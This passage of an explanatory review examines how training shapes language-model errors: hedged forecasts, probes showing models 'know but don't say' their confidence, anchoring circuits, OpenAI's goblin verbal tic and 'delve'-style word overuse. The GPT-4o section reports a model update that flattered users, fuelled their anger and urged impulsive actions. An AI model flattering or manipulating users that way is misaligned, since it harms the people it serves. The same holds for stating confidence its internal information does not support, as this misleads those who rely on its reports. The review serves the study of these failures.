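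new odds = (old odds)^√3

Since √3 is about 1.73, a forecast of 60% becomes 67%, 70% becomes 81%, and 90% becomes 98%. Forecasts below 50% move down in the same way, and a forecast of 50% does not change.

The researchers tested each step on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which here is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

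| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Mean of ten runs, corrected | 0.1076 |
| Median of expert human forecasters | 0.1110 |

Averaging the forecasts improved the Brier score by 3.6%, and moving the averages further from 50% improved it by another 5.6%. The second gain is good evidence that the averages were too close to 50%, because the correction would have worsened the score if they had been accurate or only slightly too close. For example, moving a 70% forecast to 81% improves the expected score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, the midpoint between the two.

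Alur and colleagues say that this hedging is "likely" a result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but they don't test that explanation. They give two examples of hedging from o3's written reasoning. When forecasting whether an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month, o3 lowered its estimate from 62% to 60%. When forecasting whether a swimming record would survive, it lowered its estimate from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns.

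These examples are weak evidence. The adjustments are one or two points, while the correction would raise a 60% forecast by seven. The bond index had also risen in about 61% of past months, so 60% may have been a sensible forecast even though the index then rose.

### How averaging makes forecasts timid

An average of forecasts can be too close to 50% for statistical reasons alone, without a reward or a faulty representation. Suppose a question starts at even odds, and two forecasters with separate evidence both arrive at 70%. Each one's evidence favors "yes" by 7 to 3, so their combined evidence favors it by 49 to 9, or about 84%. The mean of their forecasts is still 70%, which is too low even though neither forecaster hedged. The correction gives about 81%, which is much closer to 84%.

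If both forecasters had read the same article, 70% would have been right and the correction would have made the forecast overconfident. The right exponent therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. In this example, it is 2 if their evidence is separate and 1 if it is identical. Copies of one model that run their own searches presumably fall between these two cases. The value √3 comes from Neyman and Roughgarden's work on combining experts' forecasts, so it isn't an estimate of how much language models hedge.

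Random errors can also pull an average toward 50%. If the evidence supports 95%, one run may give 99% and another 81%, for a mean of 90%, because there is more room for error below 95% than above it. The median is less affected by skewed errors, but the median of the ten runs scored 0.1138, almost the same as the mean. Skewed errors therefore probably explain little of why the forecasts here are too close to 50%.

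The best evidence for the statistical explanation comes from human forecasts. Alur and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to the median forecasts of human experts, with about eight experts per question. The best-scoring exponent was 1.72, almost exactly √3, and RLHF can't have caused the experts' hedging. The best exponent for the AI system was 2.27, so its forecasts may have been somewhat more hedged than the experts', but the difference could also come from chance or from how much evidence the forecasters shared.

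If RLHF makes a model hedge, the forecast from each run should be underconfident, and the correction should improve it. If the hedging comes from averaging forecasts across runs, the correction should improve only the average.

### When the correction makes forecasts worse

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) reported a similar test in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, with a forecaster that used GPT-5.1 and web search on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. Correcting its forecasts with the same exponent worsened the Brier score by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542, while averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6%. One passage describes the corrected forecasts as averages of multiple runs, but their score before correction is the score of the single runs.

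GPT-5.1's prompt included a warning that the scoring would penalize overconfidence, which should, if anything, have made the forecasts more cautious and the correction more useful. The result counts against the idea that tuned models always hedge heavily. It doesn't rule out mild hedging, because the correction would overshoot if events forecast at 70% happened 74% of the time. The two systems also use different models, prompts and questions. Correcting GPT-5.1's ten-run averages as well would be a much cleaner test, but Yuan and colleagues don't include it among their baselines.

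Single runs were also noisy. When the forecaster separately estimated the probabilities of an event and its opposite, the sum typically differed from 100% by about 22 points. Averaging ten runs cut this to about 11. Noise like this makes single forecasts look overconfident. If the evidence supports 70%, but half the runs give 50% and half give 90%, the events given 90% will happen only 70% of the time. The same model can therefore look overconfident in single runs and underconfident in averages of those runs.

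Some models hardly hedge. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models whether each of 675 cancer trials had run to completion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 it would have received if it had always given the completion rate of older trials. Platt scaling lowered the score to 0.148, this time using a curve fitted to the model's own results instead of a fixed exponent.

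DeepSeek's forecasts also varied between runs. Fezzi ran it six times on a subset of 150 trials, and about a fifth of its forecasts jumped between 0 and 100. Averaging such forecasts could give 50%, even though none of them was hedged.

The models had seen many of the trials in training, so these weren't pure forecasts. Given only a description of each trial's design, DeepSeek named the exact registry number for 46% of the trials. Some of its extreme answers may therefore have been recalled from training, accurately or not.

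On average, all four models underestimated how often trials were completed, forecasting between 66% and 71% when the actual rate was 75%. Pessimism explains DeepSeek's average of 67% better than hedging toward 50% does, because most of its answers were extreme. False memories may have contributed to the low forecasts, because 30% to 53% of the trials that the models recalled as stopped had been completed.

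Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that other studies have often found stated forecasts overconfident. They trained a small language model to correct forecasts, using both outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. The model reads the question along with the original forecast, so it can adjust forecasts on different questions by different amounts. On questions from two forecasting platforms, its forecasts were generally better calibrated and more accurate than those produced by standard corrections, including Platt scaling.

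A single exponent may not suit every set of questions even for one system. When Alur and colleagues estimated the exponent from an older set of questions, they got only a little over half the gain that √3 had given. (In some of their other tests, the forecaster saw market prices, which could pull its forecasts toward them.)

### What forecasters' activations contain

If training taught models to misstate their estimates, better estimates might remain in their activations. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for them in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers had trained from Qwen3-8B using reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. The questions were open-ended, such as where a court hearing would take place, and the model gave an answer and the probability that the answer was right. On such questions, a model with no idea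 of the answer should state a probability close to zero, not 50%.

This forecaster was overconfident. Answers it gave about a 93% chance of being correct were right 70% of the time, and those it gave about 75% were right 44% of the time. Below 50%, its confidence was nearly calibrated. A general pull toward 50% would have made its high percentages too low, so that can't be the main problem here.

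The researchers trained activation probes to predict whether the model's answer would be right. They did the same for two GLM models, which had no special training for this forecasting task. The table compares the probes with stated confidence on two measures, ranking and expected calibration error (ECE). Ranking is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

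| Model | Ranking, stated | Ranking, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 75.8% | 75.6% | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.9% | 76.8% | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 69.1% | 78.3% | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that "overconfidence is less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report," but the evidence for Eternis-Forecaster doesn't really show this. The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It had also learned from outcomes how often the model was right, and a simple correction to the stated confidence could have used the same information. In a separate mathematics test with a model trained to be calibrated, stated confidence corrected this way had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

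The GLM results are stronger because those probes also ranked answers better. In some cases, though, the models' reasoning had already revealed the answer or its probability, and a probe could pick that up. When the researchers removed these cases, GLM-4.5-Air's probe kept a clear advantage of 11 points, but GLM-4.7-Flash's 5.5-point advantage could be due to chance. So at least one model seems to hold information about its forecasts that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

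The model trained on forecasting showed no such gap in ranking, possibly because rewarding accurate forecasts taught it to use its internal information when stating a probability. If so, the reward narrowed the gap between what the model represents and what it states. But these models differ in many other ways, so comparing one model before and after forecasting training would be more convincing.

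The researchers also tested whether written reasoning changes a forecaster's confidence. When they made a larger, 32-billion-parameter Eternis model answer immediately, its stated confidence was nearly the same as when it reasoned first. Across questions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90 on the main test set. This is another reason for caution about o3's written remarks on trimming its estimates, since a model's confidence may be set before it writes any reasons. Repeating the test on o3 itself would be worthwhile.

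The GLM-4.5-Air result counts against one version of the representational explanation, in which a model gives bad probabilities because it has no better information. The result is compatible with another version, in which the model has better information but, during pretraining, learned a poor way of turning it into a number. It is also compatible with the reward explanation, since a reward could distort the number without changing the information.

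To separate the effects of pretraining and rewards, researchers would need to probe the same model before and after each stage of tuning. If a base model's activations already ranked its answers much better than its stated confidence did, the gap would come from pretraining. If the gap opened only during preference tuning, the reward would more likely be the cause. Sarfati and colleagues ran a before-and-after comparison in mathematics, where a probe's ranking score was 89% for Qwen3-8B and 93% after further reinforcement learning with a calibration reward. That later training therefore didn't create the signal, but Qwen3-8B had already been tuned, so the signal could have come from pretraining or from the earlier tuning.

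## Anchoring: finding where the error is computed

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number seen just before it. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a number from a wheel of fortune, then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen a 10 and 45% among those who had seen a 65. Language models behave similarly, and several groups have looked inside them for the computation that causes it.

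### Scoring the pull of a number

The anchoring test in the cross-tuning experiment has the same form as one in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). The model picks an allocation from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Only the treatment prompt includes a question before this choice, such as "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?"

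Their general formula compares both answers with a reference value:

bias score = (control answer's distance − treatment answer's distance) ÷ larger distance

For anchoring, the natural reference is the option nearest the anchor, here 70%. If the model picks 50% without the extra question and 60% with it, its answers are 20 and 10 points from the reference, so the score is 0.5. A positive score means the answer moved toward the anchor.

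*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used a simpler score on items from the same benchmark, dividing the average shift along the scale by the length of the scale. The same two answers then score 0.1. This score treats all ten-point shifts alike, whereas the first formula gives 1 for a shift from 60% to 70% and 0.17 for a shift from 10% to 20%.

The two sets of results therefore can't show whether anchoring has declined. Malberg and colleagues' 20 models averaged 0.39, and Kraishan's seven newer models averaged 0.16, but 26 of the 27 showed anchoring. In Kraishan's study, anchoring was the only one of six biases that ran in the same direction as in humans, and it didn't weaken when models reasoned for longer. *Value Leakage* (2026) also reports strong anchoring in Claude Opus 4.8 at a high reasoning setting. On one question, the model's estimates were usually much higher when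 the prompt mentioned a high threshold than a low one.

### When following a number is an error

These scores treat any movement toward the number as bias. But someone who asks whether you plan to spend more than 74% probably has a reason for choosing that figure, so moving slightly toward it may be sensible. (A user's suggested answer is even more informative, because it is an outright claim.)

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, designed a test that separates the two cases. It presents the same number either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. The high anchor is 1.5 times the true value and the low anchor is the true value divided by 1.5. For each framing,

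anchoring index = ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors did not affect the model's answers, and 1 means that the answers followed the anchors fully. For example, if the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and 67, and the model answers 110 and 95, the index is 0.18. That much influence is an error if the anchors were random numbers, but it may be too little if they came from a reliable source. If the model can already answer correctly without the anchors, it is reasonable for them to have no effect.

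An experiment by Alur and colleagues suggests that models can give too little weight to a good estimate. They gave their forecaster 76 questions from prediction markets, with or without the current market price, which summarizes what traders believe. Lower Brier scores mean better forecasts.

| Forecast | Without market price | With market price |
|---|---|---|
| Model, no search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
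| Model, with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Market price by itself | – | 0.096 |

Without search, seeing the price improved the model's forecasts, but it would have done better by just repeating the price. If the model averaged its own forecast with the price, using the same weights on every question, then its Brier score of 0.103 means that the price had a weight of at most 65%. This limit follows because the Brier score of such an average is never worse than the weighted average of the two scores.

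With only 76 questions, the gap between 0.103 and 0.096 could be chance. The model might also have started from the price and then shifted its forecast toward 50%. With search, it was right not to copy the price, because its research added information that traders had missed. The right weight for a number depends on how much information it adds to what the model already has, so a number from a slot machine should get zero weight.

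### Anchoring before tuning

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, none of them instruction-tuned. The prompts resembled Tversky and Kahneman's, with anchors such as 10 and 65. The study computed each model's probability for every answer from 0% to 100% instead of sampling answers. The higher anchor usually raised the expected answer, typically by about 7 points.

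The upward shifts in GPT-2 were small but frequent. OpenAI released the model in 2019, years before chatbot output spread across the web, so tuning cannot explain the shifts, whether it was GPT-2's own or another model's. However, the prompts asked whether the true percentage was larger or smaller than the anchor, which could make the anchor seem relevant.

The study also measured how much the number contributed to each answer's probability. It split the prompt into four parts: an opening scene, a comparison, the question and the number. For each of the eight combinations of the other three parts, it recorded how much adding the number changed an answer's log probability. The average of these eight changes is the number's Banzhaf value.

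In GPT-Neo, the high anchor often raised the estimate even though its Banzhaf value was lower than the low anchor's. This can happen because the study averaged the values over all 101 answers. If a number makes high answers more probable and low answers less probable by the same factor, its average contribution is zero. Valencia-Clavijo cautions that the method measures the influence of parts of the prompt and doesn't identify mechanisms inside the model.

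In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) compared base and tuned versions of two models, using clearly irrelevant numbers as anchors. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the right answer, a low anchor and a high anchor (27, 15 and 49 days for one question). Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on one of the anchors. The control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same token length.

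The table gives the average shift in the expected answer, as a percentage of the range of options. It also gives the push, which is how far the anchor moved the log odds of the right answer against the anchor's option.

| Model | Shift, low anchor | Shift, high anchor | Push, low anchor | Push, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | −11.2% | +13.4% | 1.28 | 2.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | −14.1% | +20.2% | 3.69 | 7.10 |
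| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −3.5% | +4.2% | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | −6.3% | +2.3% | 0.78 | 1.41 |

Both base models' answers already moved toward the anchors, so this error can arise without a reward. The push was roughly three to six times as large in the tuned versions, but that doesn't prove tuning made the anchor more influential than other evidence. If tuning tripled every difference between the options' scores, the push would triple too. The shifts in the expected answer grew much less, and Llama's shift toward high anchors shrank.

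### Tracing the pathways

Owusu and colleagues then looked for the connections that carry the anchor's influence. They treated each model as a network of components, mainly attention heads (which move information between tokens) and feed-forward blocks (which process it at each token). Their method had four steps:

1. Run the model on the control prompt and on the anchored prompt.
2. Estimate how much each connection's change between the two runs affects the gap between the scores of the right answer and the anchor's option.
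3. Run the control prompt again, keeping the highest-ranked connections as they were and giving all the others their values from the anchored run.
4. Measure how much of the original gap survives.

The last step uses

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit protected − gap when anchored) ÷ (control gap − gap when anchored)

If the gap is 3 on the control prompt, 1 on the anchored prompt and 2.8 with the chosen connections protected, faithfulness is 0.9. The chosen connections form the circuit. Ranking connections worked much better than ranking whole components, so the anchor's influence seems to travel along particular connections rather than sit in a few "biased" components.

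Each circuit in the next table contains 5% of a model's connections. The researchers tested each circuit on the model and anchor they had used to find it, then replaced it with the circuit for the opposite anchor or for the other version of the model. A value of 1 means full recovery, and a value above 1 means the circuit overshot.

| Tested on | Own circuit | Opposite anchor's circuit | Other version's circuit |
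|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low anchor | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen tuned, low anchor | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama base, low anchor | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama tuned, low anchor | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen base, high anchor | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen tuned, high anchor | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama base, high anchor | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama tuned, high anchor | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

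Owusu and colleagues conclude that low and high anchors share pathways within a model, and that tuning changes which connections matter most. The low-anchor results support the claim about tuning, especially the drop from 0.92 to 0.29 in Qwen's base model. For high anchors, though, the circuit from the other version of the model did about as well as the same version's circuit for the opposite anchor. The ranking of connections is also imprecise, since the tuned Llama's own low-anchor circuit recovered only half as much as its high-anchor circuit. That imprecision, rather than tuning, may explain some of the failed transfers.

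The base and tuned circuits look more alike on the other measures. They shared about 65% of their connections, almost as much as low- and high-anchor circuits within one model, which shared 66% to 71%. Two random circuits of this size would share about 5%. When the researchers combined results across circuit sizes, transfer between base and tuned models scored 0.90 to 0.99, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 between anchors and about 0.3 for random connections. Tuning seems to have adjusted an existing pathway more than it built a new one.

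The pathway ran mostly through the middle and later layers in Qwen models and through earlier layers in Llama models, with little difference between the base and tuned versions.

### Early layers and attempted cures

This difference between families matters for an earlier claim that anchoring is "shallow". In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 draft 100 questions, which people then checked and filtered. Sixty questions first ask whether the answer is higher or lower than an anchor. The other 40 follow an irrelevant number. For example, "The slot machine stopped on 114" comes before a question about a pelican's weight.

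To find where the anchor acts, the researchers added noise to the model's input for important words, which disrupted its answer. They then restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones recovered the original answer. Restoring the anchor's activations helped recover it only in layers before the middle of the network.

They ran this test on only ten questions and one tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B, from the family in which Owusu and colleagues also found early pathways. The fading effect may also simply mark the point where information about the number has reached later tokens, after which restoring the activation at the number's own position can't do much.

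The 11 models tested showed clear anchoring on between 22% and 61% of questions. The two reasoning models had the lowest rates, 22% and 25%, but GPT-4o's rate was only slightly higher, at 27%. The measures also don't account for direction, so a large, consistent shift *away* from an anchor would count as anchoring.

They then tried to reduce the effect in two tuned models. The table gives the share of questions that showed anchoring.

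| Strategy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Supply background facts | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Ask it to revise its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tune it on unanchored answers | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Contrast early and final layers (better variant) | 37.5% | 38.0% |
| Have it set its own criteria first | 24.7% | 40.8% |

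With about 100 questions, differences of one or two points mean little. Setting criteria first clearly helped Llama. In Qwen, it reduced anchoring on the comparison questions but increased it for irrelevant numbers. The fine-tuning figures understate any benefit, because the researchers kept the original results for the questions they had trained on.

Kraishan tried something even simpler, asking models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered the anchoring score on all five test items, but only by 0.015 on average, and chance could explain the drop.

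### What a circuit leaves open

A circuit found in a finished model doesn't show which stage of training built it, because pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and a biased reward could all produce the same connections. Owusu and colleagues' results are evidence about the origin of anchoring only because they also examined base models. Repeating the analysis on Olmo 3's published versions would show which stage of tuning changes each part of the pathway.

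The circuit may also be useful, because connections that carry a number from the prompt to a matching answer help when the number is good evidence, such as a market price. Researchers could check this by tracing the circuit under both of Jhang's framings. If the same connections carry both random and reliable numbers, cutting those connections would make a model ignore both kinds. The error would then be the model's failure to discount the random number, and a repair would have to target that step.

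Activation probes would be weaker evidence than these circuits, because a probe could probably read "114" even if the slot machine had no effect on the model's answer. Owusu and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the answer.

### The missing test of reward models

No published study appears to have directly tested whether reward models favor anchored answers, but there is some reason to suspect that they do. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lists anchoring among the biases that can distort raters' stated preferences. For example, a rater who has just read "49" in a prompt may find a high estimate more plausible.

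A reward-model probe could test this using Owusu and colleagues' question whose right answer is 27 days. Researchers would write two responses that differ only in their estimates, 22 and 32 days, which are equally wrong. They would score both after a prompt in which the slot machine stops on 49, and again after one in which it stops on 15. Then

anchoring lean = (score of 32 − score of 22, after 49) − (score of 32 − score of 22, after 15)

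If the slot machine's number doesn't affect the reward model's scores, the lean is zero, even if the model generally gives larger numbers higher scores. If the first difference is 0.3 and the second is −0.1, the lean is 0.4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model predicts that raters would prefer the higher estimate 57% of the time after seeing 49 and 48% of the time after seeing 15. Repeating the comparison with the underlying language model's probabilities for the two estimates would show whether the lean existed before the reward model was trained on raters' preferences.

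To test whether such a lean affects behavior, researchers could train two copies of the same SFT model on prompts that contain irrelevant numbers. The reward model would see the full prompt when scoring one copy, and the prompt with the irrelevant number deleted when scoring the other. If the second copy were less anchored after training, the reward model's lean would have contributed to the error.

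## Repairs that followed from the diagnosis

No one yet knows which repair would work for anchoring. For some other errors, developers and researchers have settled on a cause and made repairs based on it. Research projects produced most of the recalibrated confidence rewards, corrections to forecasts and remedies for lost variety. The most detailed account of a repair to a widely used product is about a chatbot that mentioned goblins too often.

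### Goblins in ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1 in late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. A single "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, and no benchmark score fell. OpenAI noticed the pattern when users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in tone and staff checked its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked them to count those too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often after GPT-5.1's release, and "gremlin" 52% more often. That didn't look alarming at the time, but GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase a few months later, and the company investigated again.

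One possible explanation was that people online had started writing about goblins more, and the models had picked this up from newer text. A habit learned that way should appear in all kinds of conversation. Instead, the goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Per response, that is

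(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

This is evidence against a general trend, but it doesn't yet show that a reward was the cause. Each personality is set by a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The Nerdy prompt asked the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language." If the model had learned from pretraining that playful, nerdy people talk about goblins, this prompt could have produced the same concentration without any reward. Users who picked Nerdy may also have asked more questions about fantasy games.

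So OpenAI examined the rewards. Using Codex, its coding agent, staff took outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared them with outputs on the same task that contained neither. One reward stood out, the one meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. It tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. (That figure counts datasets. The company doesn't say how much higher the scores were.)

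The audit resembles a reward-model probe, but its outputs came from ordinary training, so they differed in more than one word. If playful answers score well and also tend to contain goblins, the reward will seem to favor goblins even if it responds only to playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and scoring it again would show whether the word itself raises the score. Rewarding either the word or playfulness would make goblins more common, but training the reward model to ignore a few words would fix the problem only if the word itself was being rewarded.

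The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. If goblins went from 1% to 3% of Nerdy responses, they might have gone from 0.01% to 0.03% of the others. So the reward changed weights that both kinds of conversation use. The rise during training is also the best evidence against pretraining as the cause, because a model's pretraining text doesn't change during reinforcement learning. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had also trained a copy without the Nerdy reward.

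The habit then got into the training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Removing the reward alone would not have been enough, because if 1% of the SFT examples mention goblins, the model will learn to mention them about that often. Filtering the data alone would have failed too, because the next round of reinforcement learning would have produced new outputs that mention goblins, and these would have ended up in later datasets.

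It had also retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking quickly dropped, as expected from the traffic figures. If the former Nerdy responses fell to the same rate as all the others, total mentions would fall by about two thirds without any change to the model's weights.

GPT-5.5 was harder to fix. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, so it had learned from the contaminated examples and possibly from the old reward as well. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the habit immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and told the model not to mention goblins and similar creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.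 An instruction like this hides the habit without removing it. OpenAI also published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction.

OpenAI's account gives no counts for a model trained after the full repair, so it doesn't show how well the repair worked. It also doesn't explain where the first mentions of goblins came from. The model must already have mentioned goblins occasionally for the reward to make the mentions more frequent. Fantasy fiction in the pretraining text is an obvious possible source, though nobody has checked.

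### A flattering update to GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had to repair a more serious error in a few days. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

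The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Later that week, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check."

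OpenAI trains on a weighted mix of rewards, so adding one reward can weaken the others. Suppose the primary reward gives one more point for correcting the user than for agreeing, while the reward from users' ratings gives two more points for agreeing than for correcting. The table shows the advantage of agreeing when the two rewards are combined.

| Weight of primary reward | Weight of users' ratings | Advantage of agreeing |
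|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −1.0 |
| 80% | 20% | −0.4 |
| 60% | 40% | +0.2 |

Shapira and colleagues proved that, at low optimization pressure, the sign of this advantage determines whether training makes the model more or less sycophantic. In this example, the new ratings do no visible harm at a weight of 20% but reverse the direction of training at 40%.

The phrase "in check" also suggests that the model already had some tendency to flatter, which the primary reward was suppressing. If so, some of that tendency could have returned because the primary reward lost influence, even if users' ratings had been neutral. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

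This diagnosis is plausible, but there's little published evidence for it. OpenAI called it an early assessment and didn't report training versions of the update that each left out one change, which could have separated the effect of the ratings from that of memory or fresher data. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The rollback undid every change at once, so it was a good emergency repair that would have worked even if the diagnosis was wrong, but it doesn't help identify the cause.

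OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem. A small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. But such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn good ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the user tests looked good.

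Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase and promised to announce smaller updates along with their known limitations. In training, it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Users would be able to choose among several default personalities, and training for this kind of feature later produced the goblins.

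### "Delve" and other overused words

After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" suddenly became much more common in scientific abstracts. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) tried to find the cause by ruling out possible explanations.

To identify the words, they first searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words whose use had risen significantly between 2020 and 2024. They set aside those with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", and kept the 50 with the steepest increases. Then they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. ChatGPT used 21 of the 50 words significantly more often than the human authors had.

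Next they considered possible causes of the overuse. The 21 words were far rarer in research abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so simple copying from pretraining text is a less likely cause. The words also weren't especially common in any national variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that they come from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria.

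Juzek and Ward tested whether a model's architecture was responsible by comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which have the same architecture. They measured each version's entropy per word on both sets of abstracts. Lower entropy means the text was more predictable to the model.

| Abstracts | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Written by ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

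The two sets were about equally predictable to the base model, while the chat version's entropy was about 16% lower on ChatGPT's abstracts. Tuning had apparently moved Llama toward ChatGPT's style. But ChatGPT's abstracts differ from people's in many ways besides these 21 words, and Llama's tuning included both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ruling out other causes is also a weak method when the researchers can't see ChatGPT's training data. Juzek and Ward suspect that the data have some influence, though they found no evidence of it.

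They then tested raters directly, but the results were inconclusive. Participants in India chose between abstracts with and without the words and showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they tended to prefer the other abstract, perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots. The researchers had also made ChatGPT insert the words whether or not they fit, which may have made those abstracts worse.

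In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) improved on both tests. They gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 abstracts and counted the words in the continuations. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 per million words in the base model to 124.9 in the tuned one, and "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The increase of over 8,000% for "nuanced" means little, because the word appeared only about once in everything the base model wrote. But the tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its continuations than in the real abstracts. Much of the overuse therefore seems to begin after pretraining.

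For the new rater experiment, the tuned Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. The researchers discarded versions containing notorious words such as "delve", then scored the rest by how many words favored by tuning they contained. They paired high-scoring and low-scoring versions of the same abstract and kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences. They recruited most participants from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia because AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South. Participants chose the version with more of the favored words 52.4% of the time.

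Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 choices as independent. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a true rate of 50%, or no preference, is within the usual margin of error.

The preference also looks too small to explain the change in the model. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.1, which would multiply the odds of the preferred version by about 2.6 at an optimization pressure (β) of 10, but "underscore" became 29 times as common. Preference tuning may have exaggerated the raters' taste, as seems to have happened with hedging, or the examples used in SFT may have contributed. Raters seem to have disliked "nuanced", the word with the largest percentage increase. They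 chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word.

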